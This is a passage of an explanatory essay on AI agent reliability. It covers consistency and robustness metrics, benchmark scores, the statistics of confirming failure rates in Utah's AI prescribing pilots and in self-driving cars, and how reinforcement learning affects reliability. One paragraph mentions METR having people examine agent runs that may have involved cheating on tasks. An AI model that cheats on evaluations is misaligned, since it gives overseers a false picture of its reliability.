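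That would account for much of the gap, but it would keep the agent below 0.9 of a nine no matter how long its horizon grew. Some obstacles, such as a missing password or an undocumented convention, may be easy to remove. Others, such as the inability to remember last week's work, are among Karpathy's reasons for expecting agents to take a decade.

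## Do agents become more consistent as they become more accurate?

Two agents that each fail one task in ten can differ a good deal in usefulness. If one always fails at the same tasks, its users can learn which ones and do those themselves, but if the other fails at random, its users have to check everything. A success rate doesn't capture this difference. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tried to measure it in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, and concluded that two years of large gains in accuracy had brought only small gains in reliability.

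### What the study tested

The study tested 15 models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released between March 2024 and May 2026. It used GAIA, a set of 165 questions that require web searches, files and several steps of reasoning. People typically get more than 90% of GAIA questions right. The study also used the 26 airline tasks from τ-bench in which other researchers had found no errors.

Each model tried every task five times. The researchers also ran the tasks with three kinds of changes. They had GPT-4o reword the instructions as a hurried person might type them, with typos and abbreviations. They made tools fail with timeouts and server errors. And they changed the format of the data, so a departure at "14:00:00" became one at "2:00 PM". After each task, the agent rated its confidence in its answer from 0 to 100.

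From these runs they calculated twelve metrics in four groups:

| Dimension | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Consistency | Whether repeated runs end the same way, take the same actions and cost about the same |
| Robustness | How much of its accuracy an agent keeps when wording, tools or formats change |
| Predictability | Whether the agent's stated confidence matches its results |
| Safety | How often the agent breaks rules, and how much harm that does |

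The overall reliability score is the average of the first three, on a scale from 0 to 1. It excludes safety because an average would hide rare disasters.

### How outcome consistency works

The metric closest to everyday reliability is outcome consistency:

C = (1/T) × Σ (2pₜ − 1)²

Here T is the number of tasks and pₜ is the share of runs of task t that succeed. A task scores 1 if the agent always passes or always fails it, and 0 if it passes half the time. Three imaginary agents show the effect, each trying five tasks five times:

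| Successes on each task | Accuracy | Outcome consistency |
|---|---|---|
| 5, 5, 5, 0, 0 | 60% | 1.00 |
| 5, 4, 3, 3, 0 | 60% | 0.49 |
| 3, 3, 3, 3, 3 | 60% | 0.04 |

With only five runs, luck flatters the erratic agents. One that tossed a coin on every task would score 0.2 on average, not 0.

An earlier version of the formula gave zero to any task with mixed results, according to Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the study's online scoreboard. Scores then ranged from 0.30 to 0.75. With the corrected formula and a newer set of models, they range from 0.55 to 0.87. A score of 0.85 means about one task in five had mixed results.

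### What the study found

The tracker's figures, averaged over the two benchmarks, give a fairly direct answer to whether consistency rises with accuracy:

| Accuracy | Number of agents | Outcome consistency |
|---|---|---|
| 17–28% | 3 | 0.69–0.80 |
| 44–53% | 5 | 0.55–0.73 |
| 62–71% | 3 | 0.69–0.71 |
| 75–80% | 4 | 0.81–0.87 |

Consistency falls at first and then rises as accuracy increases. An agent that can do hardly anything fails the same way every time, so the least accurate agent, at 16.7%, is more consistent than all but four of the others. Agents in the middle are less consistent because they can do many tasks only some of the time. The four most accurate agents are also the four most consistent.

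This pattern may partly explain another result, that small models are often at least as consistent as large ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models have more ways to solve a problem and so vary more between runs. Sampling settings may also have contributed. The researchers turned off random sampling where they could, but this wasn't possible for reasoning models, which include several of the newest and strongest, so those ran on their makers' default settings.

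Overall reliability rose moderately on τ-bench and barely on GAIA, where GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable than their predecessors. The authors think τ-bench's narrow range of possible actions makes consistent behaviour easier. Agents also tended to choose the same kinds of action on each run but in a different order. Consistency scores ranged from 0.77 to 0.90 for the mix of actions and from 0.58 to 0.78 for their order.

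Most agents were robust to broken tools and changed formats, but the broken-tool test was mild. The researchers injected a fault into 20% of calls. According to their pseudocode, the test program then retried each failed call up to three times, with a 30%, 50% and then 70% chance of recovery. Only about a tenth of the faults would remain after the retries, so the agent would have faced an error on about 2% of calls.

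Rewording the instructions without changing their meaning caused more trouble, with agents keeping between 76% and 96% of their accuracy. An agent that succeeds 80% of the time and keeps 90% of that accuracy falls to 72%, so its failure rate rises from 20% to 28%. The drops were larger on GAIA, where an agent that reads a question slightly differently may run a completely different search.

The predictability results were mixed. Calibration, which measures whether an agent that reports 80% confidence is right 80% of the time, improved clearly in recent models, especially Claude. Discrimination, which measures whether an agent is more confident when it succeeds than when it fails, improved on τ-bench but stalled or got worse on GAIA. An agent that reports 70% confidence on every task and gets 70% right has perfect calibration but no discrimination.

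An agent needs the second ability, discrimination, to ask for help, as a Waymo car does when it encounters a confusing scene. On the tracker, discrimination ranges from 0.54 to 0.75, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The most accurate agent scores 0.54, so handing its least confident answers to a person would be little better than handing over answers at random. The study used agents' own confidence ratings because those are available to ordinary customers. A separate model trained to spot failures might do better.

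### Why slow progress here doesn't mean slow nines

Rabanser and colleagues built the metrics so that an agent can't raise its score just by succeeding more often. In their summary, they distinguish accuracy, which is about how often an agent fails, from reliability, which is about the nature of those failures.

Suppose an agent always fails 20 out of 100 tasks and always passes the rest. If its developer fixes 18 of the 20, the failure rate drops from 20% to 2%, a gain of one nine, while outcome consistency stays at 1. Consistency can therefore stay flat while an agent gains nines very quickly, so a flat trend doesn't support Karpathy's claim about how much work each nine takes.

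The word "reliability" causes some of the confusion. Engineers normally use it to mean the probability that a system works without failure for a stated time under stated conditions, which is much closer to what nines measure. Rabanser and colleagues argue that this definition doesn't yet fit agents, because nobody has agreed on what counts as a failure or on the range of tasks an agent will face. Pan, Hong and Xie (*Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, 2026) are more confident that the established methods can be adapted, but they agree that average accuracy measures only capability. They want evaluators to report how often an agent succeeds on all of k attempts.

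Rabanser and colleagues argue that greater capability would ensure reliability only if it brought perfect accuracy, which they expect to stay out of reach because researchers keep building harder tests. Below perfect accuracy, they say, two equally accurate models can behave very differently. Developers can debug a model that fails on the same tasks every run and put guardrails around it, but they can't do this for a model that fails on different tasks each run.

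Consistency is worth measuring separately, but high accuracy guarantees some consistency well before accuracy is perfect. An agent with average accuracy a must have an outcome consistency of at least (2a − 1)², which is 0.36 at 80% accuracy, 0.64 at 90% and 0.96 at 99%. An agent with two nines of accuracy (99%) will therefore be consistent even if its developer wasn't aiming for consistency.

Higher accuracy does not raise robustness in the same way. If an agent with 99.9% accuracy keeps 99% of that accuracy when customers phrase requests in their own words, its robustness score of 0.99 looks excellent, but its success rate has fallen to 98.9%, a loss of a whole nine.

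The gains also look less small on a different scale. Between the lowest- and highest-ranked agents on the tracker, accuracy rises by 58 percentage points and reliability by only 18, from 0.69 to 0.87. But the failure rate falls by a factor of 3.3 and the shortfall in reliability by a factor of 2.4, which is a much narrower gap. (Those two agents are not necessarily the oldest and the newest.)

In their summary, Rabanser and colleagues admit that reliability can improve more slowly than accuracy and still improve quickly. By their calculation, a straight-line projection of their earlier results would reach perfect reliability in three years. They don't believe this projection because they expect each tenfold cut in unreliability to be as hard as the last. That is Karpathy's premise applied to their own index, and they present it as an expectation rather than a finding.

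### Witkin's case that agents lack even one nine

In *AI's Reliability Gap*, a mid-2026 essay for Arachne, the writer Nathan Witkin lists ten recent benchmarks, mostly of realistic professional work, and concludes that no model is "even close" to one nine on them. The best scores were 37% on banking support, 44–49% on three kinds of software engineering, and 78% on tax work. In a test of program security, the best agent's code worked 73% of the time but was secure only 29% of the time.

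Witkin expects the problem to last, though he says nobody can be confident of that. Accuracy has risen roughly in a straight line while computing power grew exponentially, and he doubts computing power can keep growing so fast. Recent training methods work best where a program can check the answers, as in mathematics and coding. Businesses also keep changing, so a model could need expensive retraining for work that a clever person could learn in a few days. On two of his benchmarks with enough history, models had improved more slowly than on a general index of capability.

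Witkin's evidence is mixed. On one of the ten benchmarks, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 96% with little material to read, and its score fell to 14.7% only as the material grew about thirtyfold. He also criticises the usual capability index for counting single attempts, but only three of his own ten scores count repeated success.

Scores on some of the leaderboards have changed since. The banking benchmark, a descendant of τ-bench, asks an agent to resolve customers' problems using about 700 internal documents. Barres (2026), one of its makers, reported that the best success rate rose from 25.5% in March to 37.4% in May. By the start of December, Alibaba's Qwen3.8 Max led with 51.3%, according to the *τ³-Banking Benchmark* page of Artificial Analysis, an independent testing firm. The best success rate doubled in nine months, but in nines it rose only from 0.13 to 0.31.

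The lowest score on Witkin's list came from AA-Briefcase, where agents work through simulated projects that last several weeks and contain thousands of files. When it launched in June, the best model met every criterion on 3% of tasks, according to The Decoder's *New benchmark exposes how badly AI struggles with real knowledge work*. That model, Claude Fable 5, has since dropped out of the top fifteen on Artificial Analysis' *AA-Briefcase v1.1*. The leaderboard ranks models by a relative score, like chess ratings, so it doesn't show how many tasks the new leaders complete in full.

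Newer tests mostly support Witkin on broad office work, but not on programming. On Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam v1.1*, which has 122 tasks from 55 lines of business, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon has the best pass rate, at 45.9%. In Kryukov and Petrov (2026), Claude Fable 5.1 attempted 21 real tasks in Ruby on Rails, a toolkit for building websites, three times each and succeeded in 58 of 63 runs, or 92%. That is one nine, though on a small set of tasks in one popular framework.

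### Hard tasks or erratic agents?

Pass^k helps distinguish failures caused by hard tasks from failures caused by erratic behaviour. It would equal p^k if all tasks were equally hard, and the further it rises above p^k, the more the failures are concentrated in particular tasks.

| Test and model | Single attempt | All k attempts | Expected if every task were equally hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banking support, GPT-5.5 | 37% | 21% (k = 4) | 2% |
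| In-car assistant, Claude Opus 4.6 | 67% | 58% (k = 3) | 30% |
| Rails programming, Claude Fable 5.1 | 92% | 86–90% (k = 3) | 78% |
| Tax work, GPT-5.5 Pro | 78% | 29% (k = 5) | 29% |

The banking and tax figures are from Witkin, and the in-car figures are from CAR-bench's *Dev Set Leaderboard*, which lists only the organisers' own runs of older models. The range for Rails follows from Kryukov and Petrov's totals. Fable 5.1 had five failed runs. Three were on one of the 21 tasks, which it never solved, and the other two were on one or two other tasks.

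In the first three rows, agents succeed every time on most of the tasks they can solve at least once. The banking score is low mainly because of tasks that were too hard for GPT-5.5. The tax result seems to show inconsistency instead, but somebody may have calculated the 29% from the average rather than measuring it. It matches the formula exactly, which would require every task to be equally hard for the model, and real tasks almost never are.

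On CAR-bench, accuracy also rose slightly without a gain in consistency. GPT-5.2 succeeded on 68% of single attempts, compared with 65% for the older GPT-5, but it succeeded in all three attempts on 53% of tasks, compared with 54% for GPT-5. Differences this small may be noise.

Accounting tasks provide better evidence of erratic behaviour. Mercor's *Introducing new APEX-Accounting benchmark, built with Ramp* describes 160 tasks from simulated companies closing their books at month-end, with eight runs per model. Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 fully solved 21.5% of the tasks at least once, the highest share of any model. No model solved more than 2.6% of the tasks on all eight runs. Muse Spark was therefore consistently successful on at most about 12% of the tasks it solved at least once.

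Difficulty matters there too, since 58% of the tasks were never fully solved by any model. The grading is also strict, because each task has about 14 criteria, and a model with an independent 95% chance of meeting each one would meet them all on only about half the tasks. Accountants wrote and solved the tasks, so people can do them, but a second accountant might not meet every criterion on the first attempt either.

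The cleanest test of behaviour on Witkin's list is Human-in-Loop-Bench, which removes or muddles some of the information in programming and database tasks. The agent can recover it by asking a simulated user. Models solved 75–89% of tasks at least once in three tries with complete information, but 4–24% when some was missing or unclear. The tasks were otherwise the same, so most of that drop comes from agents failing to notice what they didn't know or to ask for it. This failure fits the weak discrimination that Rabanser and colleagues measured.

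Agents will probably keep scoring low on new benchmarks, because benchmark makers choose tasks that current models can't do. The best score on the newest test can therefore stay below one nine for years while agents' failure rate on any particular job keeps falling. An employer with a single recurring job can try an agent on it many times and hand over the job only if the agent keeps succeeding. This works well when the agent tends to fail the same tasks each time, as it mostly did in the in-car tests, but badly when it fails different tasks at different times, as it did in the accounts.

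## How can anyone tell that another nine has been reached?

An employer who tries an agent on a recurring job before handing the job over must decide how many successes in a row are enough. Each additional nine the employer wants to confirm requires ten times as many. This testing adds to the work of achieving the nine, and at high reliability it can take more work than achieving the nine did.

### The rule of three

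Suppose an agent fails a share f of its tasks, and its failures are independent. The chance that it gets through n tasks without a failure is

(1 − f)^n

If that chance is below 5% for some value of f, a tester who sees n clean tasks can rule out that value with 95% confidence. The highest failure rate the tester can't rule out is the one for which (1 − f)^n = 0.05. Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − f) ≈ −3, and since ln(1 − f) is close to −f for small f,

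f ≈ 3/n

Statisticians call this the rule of three. For 99% confidence, the 3 becomes 4.6. A single failure during the test raises the number of trials needed by more than half:

| Nines to confirm | Trials needed with no failures | Trials needed with one failure |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | 47 |
| 2 | 300 | 470 |
| 3 | 3,000 | 4,700 |
| 4 | 30,000 | 47,000 |
| 5 | 300,000 | 470,000 |

An agent also has to be much more reliable than the level being claimed to have a good chance of passing. One that succeeds 99.5% of the time has more than two nines, but it has only a 22% chance of completing 300 tasks without a failure. Testing takes the most trials when the agent's true failure rate is close to the threshold. An agent that fails 0.8% of its tasks needs about 12,000 trials to have an 80% chance of showing that its failure rate is below 1%.

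### Utah's prescribing pilots

In October 2026, Utah let an AI from the start-up Nolla Health begin prescribing acne treatments without a doctor's visit. According to *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026), a physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews decisions afterwards for the next 400, and then checks a weekly sample.

If the first 100 cases contain no failures, they support a failure rate below 3%. All 500 without a failure would support a rate below 0.6%, or about 2.2 nines. (KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments* reports that Zaid Fadul, the company's medical adviser, put the second stage at about 500 further patients, which would lower the limit to 0.5%.) Fadul also says the company tested the AI on more than 10,000 cases beforehand. If it got every one right, those cases would support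 a rate below 0.03%, a much lower limit than the reviewed patients can support. But Fadul gives no error count, and the test cases are useful evidence only to the extent that they resemble real patients.

These limits assume that the reviewing physician catches every mistake. If physicians catch only half of the errors, 500 cases in which they found none support an error rate below 1.2%. If they caught only 13.6%, the share of dangerous commands that testers stopped in Anthropic's experiment, the limit would be 4.4%.

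Utah's earlier pilot, in which an AI from the company Doctronic renews existing prescriptions, raises the question of what counts as a failure. Deseret News (2026) reports Doctronic's claim that its system matches physicians' treatment plans 99% of the time. At that rate, the chance of 250 matches in a row is 8%, so reviewers should expect two or three disagreements and will have to judge who was right. Stanford's Freeman Spogli Institute's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program* describes physicians checking the first 250 patients in real time and the next 1,000 afterwards. In Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah*, the 250-patient check applies to each class of medication. With ten classes, 2,500 clean reviews would support an overall failure rate below 0.12%, but the upper limit for any one class, such as blood thinners,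 would still be 1.2%.

A limit of 0.6% may be good enough for acne creams. Nolla's AI prescribes only topical treatments and passes everything else to a clinician. Besides the count of clean cases, the state relies on the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), which limits the permission to 12 months and prevents the company from using its terms of service to escape liability for medical harm.

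### Cars and aircraft software

Rarer and more serious failures require far more trials. In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report for the research institute RAND, Kalra and Paddock applied the same reasoning to cars. In 2013, there were 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles driven in the United States. To show with 95% confidence that a self-driving car is no worse, its maker would have to log 275 million miles without a death. A hundred cars, more than any company was known to have at the time, would need 12.5 years to cover that distance, driving day and night at 25 miles an hour.

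Waymo's 271 million driverless miles by mid-2026 are almost exactly that distance. Even with no deaths, those miles would barely show that its cars match human drivers. A single death, whoever caused it, would raise the requirement to about 435 million miles. Showing that a car is 20% better than human drivers, with an 80% chance of the test succeeding, takes 11 billion miles, and showing that it is 5% better takes 215 billion.

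Injuries are much easier to measure because they are more common. Kalra and Paddock put the required injury-free distance at 3.9 million miles, and after 7.1 million miles Waymo's rate of injury crashes was already clearly far below that of human drivers. The same fleet can therefore have very good evidence about common failures but almost none about rarer, worse ones.

The calculation assumes that nothing is known about the car's safety before it is driven. In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a December 2025 exchange on a safety engineers' mailing list, one researcher objects that nobody would develop a car without taking many other precautions, so the miles driven should add to whatever confidence those precautions justify. The objection is fair, but the researcher says strong claims would still be hard to prove.

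Aviation has even stricter targets. Rabanser and colleagues cite the US regulator's target of one catastrophic error per billion flight hours as a model of how engineers set limits on severe failures. This target is less extreme than it sounds, because a fleet of 1,000 aircraft with that error rate would still have about a 10% chance of one such failure over 30 years, according to *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993).

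*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) considers flight software with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. No practical test can confirm a failure rate that low, because even with 10,000 copies running side by side, the first failure would take 114 years to appear, on average.

They also asked whether a team could extrapolate from the faults it had already fixed. In one program from an earlier experiment, five fixes had cut the failure rate from 98% of inputs to 0.08%, a gain of three nines. Each nine took between one and two fixes, which fits Karpathy's premise well. At that pace, the program would need 23 fixes to become reliable enough for the aircraft. But each fault is about four times as rare as the one before, so the 23rd would take 340,000 years to appear.

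Littlewood and Strigini reached the same conclusion by asking what a person with no other information should believe after t₀ hours without a failure. They derive the probability of surviving a further t hours as

t₀ / (t₀ + t)

Software that has run for 1,000 hours without a failure has an even chance of running another 1,000 without one. To have even odds of a billion failure-free hours, you would have to watch it run without failure for a billion hours, unless you had strong reasons to trust it beforehand. "Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems" examined other grounds for trust, including mathematical proofs and a developer's record with similar products, and found that they helped but fell well short of such targets.

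### Wrong answers and old results

Measuring the reliability of AI agents is also difficult because the tests can contain errors. Rabanser and colleagues used only 26 of the original 50 airline tasks in τ-bench because other researchers had found errors in the remaining 24. If each of those errors made the scoring program reject correct work, a perfect agent would have scored 52% on the full set, or 0.3 of a nine.

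Even a small error rate in the answer key can hide a whole nine. If the key wrongly rejects 1% of correct work, an agent that fails 0.1% of its tasks will appear to fail about 1.1%, and one that fails 0.01% will appear to fail about 1.01%. An evaluator can recover some of the difference by checking every recorded failure by hand, since there are only about 11 in each 1,000 runs. But an answer key can also accept bad work, and finding those cases means checking the nearly 1,000 passes.

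This is one reason METR gives for not publishing 99% time horizons. A few broken tasks, or a different choice of method, would change the result too much. METR would also need many more very short tasks, which are harder to design and to time people on. Hamilton, who fitted the Weibull curve to METR's data, estimated that it would take more than 10,000 to 20,000 tasks to distinguish the rival curves at failure rates around 0.01%. At that rate, 10,000 tasks produce one failure on average, which would be enough to rule out a curve that predicted ten failures but not one that predicted two.

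Running the same tasks more often is a poor substitute for adding new ones. Agents that pass one of METR's tasks once usually pass it again, so repeated runs are far from independent. METR runs each task six times, for about 1,000 runs per model. If all of them succeeded, applying the rule of three to the 228 tasks would put the failure rate below 1.3%, which is slightly short of two nines. Applying the rule to the runs would lower that limit to 0.3%, but only by treating them as independent.

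The evidence also goes out of date. Strictly, the count of clean trials for the rule of three starts again at zero after every update, because a changed model is a new product. Littlewood and Strigini warn that there is no limit to how much a bad fix can increase a program's unreliability. The developer's record of successful updates gives only limited confidence in the next one. By their formula, if all of n earlier attempts succeeded, and you knew nothing else, the chance that the next one will succeed is (n + 1)/(n + 2). A company whose last eight updates all kept an agent up to standard would have a 90% chance with the ninth, which is one nine of confidence in the update, however many nines the agent had before it.

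New tasks weaken old results in the same way, because test results predict reliability in use only when the test cases are a fair sample of the real ones. If a customer starts sending contracts to an agent that was tested on invoices, the test cases are no longer a fair sample, even if the model hasn't changed.

### Which kinds of evidence scale

Software agents nevertheless have a large advantage over cars and aircraft. Flight software handles ten or more inputs a second, so even a tiny chance of failure per input adds up quickly, while an agent might do only one job an hour. Butler and Finelli calculated how long it would take to confirm their billion-to-one standard for slower systems if each test took a tenth of a second. It would take about 32 years for a system that receives one input an hour, and 16 days for one that receives one a month. They doubted that a slow system could ever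 be tested that quickly, and agents can't be, since a single job can take minutes or hours. But a developer can run thousands of copies at once, and most agents need far fewer nines than an aircraft.

When a program can check the results, a developer with more computing power can run more tests. Epoch AI estimates that the capacity to run agents has been growing 4.6-fold a year. At that rate, a developer that kept using the same share of its capacity for tests could run ten times as many every 18 months, enough to confirm another nine, provided the tests didn't get longer. The developer can also repeat all the tests after each update, which largely solves the problem of old results, whereas Waymo can't drive 271 million miles again every time it changes its software.

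Littlewood and Strigini returned to the subject almost 20 years later in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011). They agreed that cheap computers had made very extensive testing feasible, so they thought the main doubt was now whether the test equipment and the answers could be trusted. They also rejected the fixed limits that others had drawn from their earlier paper, such as one failure in 10,000 uses, because the limit depends on the system and the evidence people can collect about it. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, similarly argues that software reliability can be measured in at least one meaningful case, but that measuring it is unlikely to be practical in every case.

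Each additional nine takes ten times as much human review to confirm. If a physician takes five minutes to review a prescription, 3,000 reviews take 250 hours and 30,000 take 2,500 hours, more than a year of full-time work. The next nine would take more than ten years. Even with automatically scored tasks, METR needs one to two weeks to evaluate a model, though the runs should in theory take about a day. Much of the extra time goes to repairing broken tasks and having people examine runs that may have involved cheating.

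Monitoring an agent in use is cheaper because customers' real tasks serve as the trials. It works when failures come to light without anyone looking for them and someone also counts the successes. According to the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people*, US companies must report self-driving crashes but not the miles they drive, so outsiders can't calculate a failure rate unless the company volunteers its mileage, as Waymo does. Utah's monthly reports include the number of patients and any outcomes the company has observed, but a patient who gets the wrong cream and stops using the service may never be counted as a failure.

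A weekly sample like Nolla's catches some of those quiet failures and stays up to date. If physicians checked 50 cases a week and found no errors, a year's sample would support a failure rate below 0.12%. Confirming another nine at the same pace would take ten years, and the company will presumably have replaced the model long before then.

Small customers can't collect this evidence alone. A business that closes its books once a month would need 25 years to record 300 clean closings. A supplier with 300 such customers could record that many in a month, but counting them together assumes that closing each customer's books is the same task. Littlewood and Strigini knew of no way to convert a program's reliability in one setting into its reliability in another.

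## Can reinforcement learning turn occasional success into reliable success?

An automatic check that can confirm a nine can also help produce one. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks, a program scores the attempts, and training makes the model more likely to repeat whatever scored well. This is the basis of an optimistic reply to Karpathy, which holds that adding nines takes much less work than achieving the first success. On this view, an agent that fixes a certain kind of bug one time in five can already do the job, so training only has to make it do so consistently.

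Mroueh (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, gives this idea a mathematical form. The paper analyses GRPO, the algorithm that trained the Chinese reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, and proves that it raises a model's chance of success above its starting level. After each round of training,

odds of success = starting odds × e^(1/(βσ)), with σ = √(p(1 − p))

Here p is the success rate in the previous round, and β sets the penalty for drifting from the original model. As failures get rarer, σ shrinks and the multiplier grows. With β at 1, a model that starts at 50% reaches 88% after one round, 96% after two, 99.3% after three and 99.999% after four.

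Those figures assume that every round finds the best possible model and uses the exact success rate. Real training has to estimate that rate from a handful of attempts, which makes the later nines much slower to reach.

### How the training works

GRPO stands for group relative policy optimisation. One step on a bug-fixing task goes like this:

1. The model attempts the same task several times, often eight.
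2. A program gives each attempt a 1 if the tests pass and a 0 if they don't.
3. The algorithm subtracts the group's average from each score and divides the result by the group's standard deviation.
4. It adjusts the model so that attempts with a positive result become more likely and attempts with a negative result less likely.

If six of the eight attempts succeed, the average is 0.75 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each success gets +0.58 and each failure gets −1.73. If only two succeed, each success gets +1.73 and each failure gets −0.58. The rarer outcome always gets more weight, so the model learns mostly from rare successes at first and from rare failures later.

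If all eight attempts get the same score, every result is zero and the model learns nothing from the group. Training programs usually skip such groups, according to *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026). The model must therefore already succeed occasionally. Davis and Recht (2025) point out in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?* that no version of the method can make progress if neither the model nor its engineers can produce a correct answer.

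### Why the signal fades

Groups in which every attempt succeeds are just as useless, and they become the norm as the model improves:

| Success rate | Groups of eight with at least one failure |
|---|---|
| 90% | 57% |
| 99% | 7.7% |
| 99.9% | 0.8% |
| 99.99% | 0.08% |

A toy model with one task and one adjustable number, θ, illustrates the effect on the pace of training. Let the success rate be p = 1/(1 + e^(−θ)) and the failure rate f = 1 − p. A small change in θ changes p by p(1 − p) times as much, which is close to f when failures are rare. Plain policy gradient, the simplest training method, moves θ in proportion to that slope. So θ rises at a rate of about f, and each bit of that rise lowers the failure rate by about f times as much:

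df/dt = −f², which gives f ≈ 1/t

After t steps the failure rate is about 1/t, so each nine takes ten times as many steps in total as the one before.

GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which is close to √f when failures are rare, so the division boosts the signal. θ then rises at a rate of √f, which gives f ≈ 4/t², and reaching each further nine takes only about three times as many total steps as reaching the one before. Davis and Recht show that dividing by the variance instead amounts to maximising the log-odds of success. In the toy model the log-odds are θ, which then rises at a constant rate, so each further nine takes the same number of additional steps, as in Karpathy's march of nines.

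Both of these faster rates need very large groups. In groups of eight, a single failure produces the same push whether the true failure rate is 1% or 0.01%, and groups without a failure produce no push, so the average push is again proportional to f. By Davis and Recht's formula for finite groups, once success passes roughly 90%, dividing by the standard deviation only makes plain policy gradient √7, or about 2.6, times faster, and the failure rate goes back to falling as 1/t. Keeping the 1/t² rate until failures drop to one in a thousand would take groups of about a thousand attempts each.

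More general theory suggests the same. Mei, Xiao and colleagues (2020), in *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods*, proved that plain policy gradient closes the gap to the best possible behaviour no faster than 1/t, where t is the number of updates, even with perfect information about which way to adjust. With that information, other methods can close the gap exponentially. But Mei, Dai and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding the Effect of Stochasticity in Policy Optimization*, proved that a method that learns only from its own sampled attempts either goes no faster than 1/t or risks settling permanently on the wrong behaviour. Both proofs concern small problems in which every action has its own adjustable number, so they are only a guide to how language models behave.

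A rate of 1/t is still better than most engineered products achieve, since it equals a slope of 1 in Duane's formula. As with Zoox's test cars, each additional nine takes ten times as many attempts as the last but about the same number of failures.

### Getting more out of rare failures

*LEGO-RL* (Du, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) shows the signal fading during the training of a coding agent built on Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, an open model from Alibaba. The agent went through 2,699 programming tasks three times, making eight attempts at each task on each pass. The share of groups of eight that were all successes or all failures rose from 44.7% on the first pass to 51.4% on the last, because the agent solved more tasks on all eight attempts. An average attempt took about 15 minutes. At 99.9% success, finding one failure on one task would take about 1,000 attempts, or 256 hours of running time, though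 many attempts can run at once.

Developers can strengthen the signal by choosing tasks that a model solves only some of the time. Du and colleagues had another model try each candidate task four times, and kept only the tasks it solved one to three times. This removed most of the candidates, because the model never solved 73% of them and always solved 13%. Training on the screened tasks produced a lasting gain on new tasks, while training on the same number of randomly chosen unscreened tasks did not.

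Training on harder tasks doesn't necessarily make an agent more reliable at easy ones, though. An agent that gets one invoice in a thousand wrong may learn little about invoices from rewriting a database. *POPE* (2026) describes another difficulty, ray interference, in which improving on problems the model can already solve competes with learning to solve new ones.

Another approach is to start from the failures. In *Training Reasoning Models on Saturated Problems via Failure-Prefix Conditioning*, Kim, Shrestha and colleagues (2026) had a small model attempt each of 7,500 mathematics problems 128 times. It failed between one and seven times on 2,147 of them. Ordinary reinforcement learning on those problems raised the model's average on five mathematics tests only from 40.6% to 40.7%.

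The researchers then took one failed attempt at each problem, cut it off partway, and trained the model to continue from there. They chose the cut so that about half the continuations would succeed, which gives the strongest training signal. The average rose to 44.5%, slightly more than the 44.0% from training on an equal number of new problems of medium difficulty. A second round with fresh failures raised it to 45.0%.

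This makes each failure much more useful, but Kim and colleagues acknowledge that finding the failures takes a lot of computing. The gain was also small in nines. On the easiest of the five tests, accuracy rose from 83.5% to 86.6%, which is less than a tenth of a nine. The model also got better at recovering from a bad start, but in exchange it benefited less from a good one.

The toy model leaves out the way lessons from one task can carry over to others, which is probably the biggest help. During Du and colleagues' training, the share of runs in which the agent reread a file it had edited rose from 74% to 98%. Malformed tool calls fell from 1.07% of calls to 0.15%, a gain of 0.85 of a nine in one training run. An agent can garble a tool call on any task, so training on tasks it often fails can also make it more reliable on tasks it almost never fails.

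Training on other tasks does not help with a fault specific to one task. If one supplier out of thousands has two bank accounts, the agent may have to encounter that supplier to learn about it. How fast reinforcement learning adds later nines therefore depends largely on how many of the remaining failures have a common cause.

Recovering from mistakes would be an especially valuable general skill, but training has improved it only modestly. After a command failed, Du and colleagues' agent went on to solve the task 63.9% of the time early in training and 66.8% late in training. *OpenForgeRL* (2026) found a clearer improvement in agents that handle a wider range of jobs, but recovery was still their weakest skill after training.

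### New abilities or better odds?

Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning teaches models anything new or only makes them succeed more often at what they could already do. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared models before and after training on mathematics, programming and problems with images. The trained models solved more problems when each model had a single attempt, but the original models caught up and then overtook them when each had tens or hundreds of attempts. On one mathematics test, an original model with 32 billion parameters was about 9% ahead at 128 attempts.

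Lucky guesses don't seem to explain this. When the researchers read the solutions to some of the hardest problems, they found that the original models had usually produced at least one valid line of reasoning. In programming, a model is very unlikely to pass a full set of tests by guessing.

The result partly supports the optimistic reply. Training made occasional successes more frequent, raising the single-attempt success rate on the training problems from 26.1% to 42.5% in one run. But the conversion to reliable success was far from complete. Yue and colleagues used six training algorithms, and with each one, the trained model's single-attempt success rate on new problems stayed more than 40 percentage points below the share the original model could solve at least once in 256 attempts.

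Training also made the model worse at some problems. As the single-attempt success rate rose, the share of problems solved at least once in 256 attempts fell, and on some problems that the model had occasionally solved, the success rate dropped to zero. A model can't easily recover from that, because a group of attempts with no successes provides no training signal.

Later work found that longer or broader training helps. In Kim and colleagues' summary, *ProRL* (2025) took many more training steps and improved both pass@1 and pass@k, and *BroRL* (2025) got past ProRL's plateau by sampling hundreds of attempts per problem. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) identified problems at the edge of a model's ability, gave the model guidance from a teacher on them, and then used reinforcement learning to consolidate what it had learned. This raised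 both pass@1 and pass@256 for models from three families.

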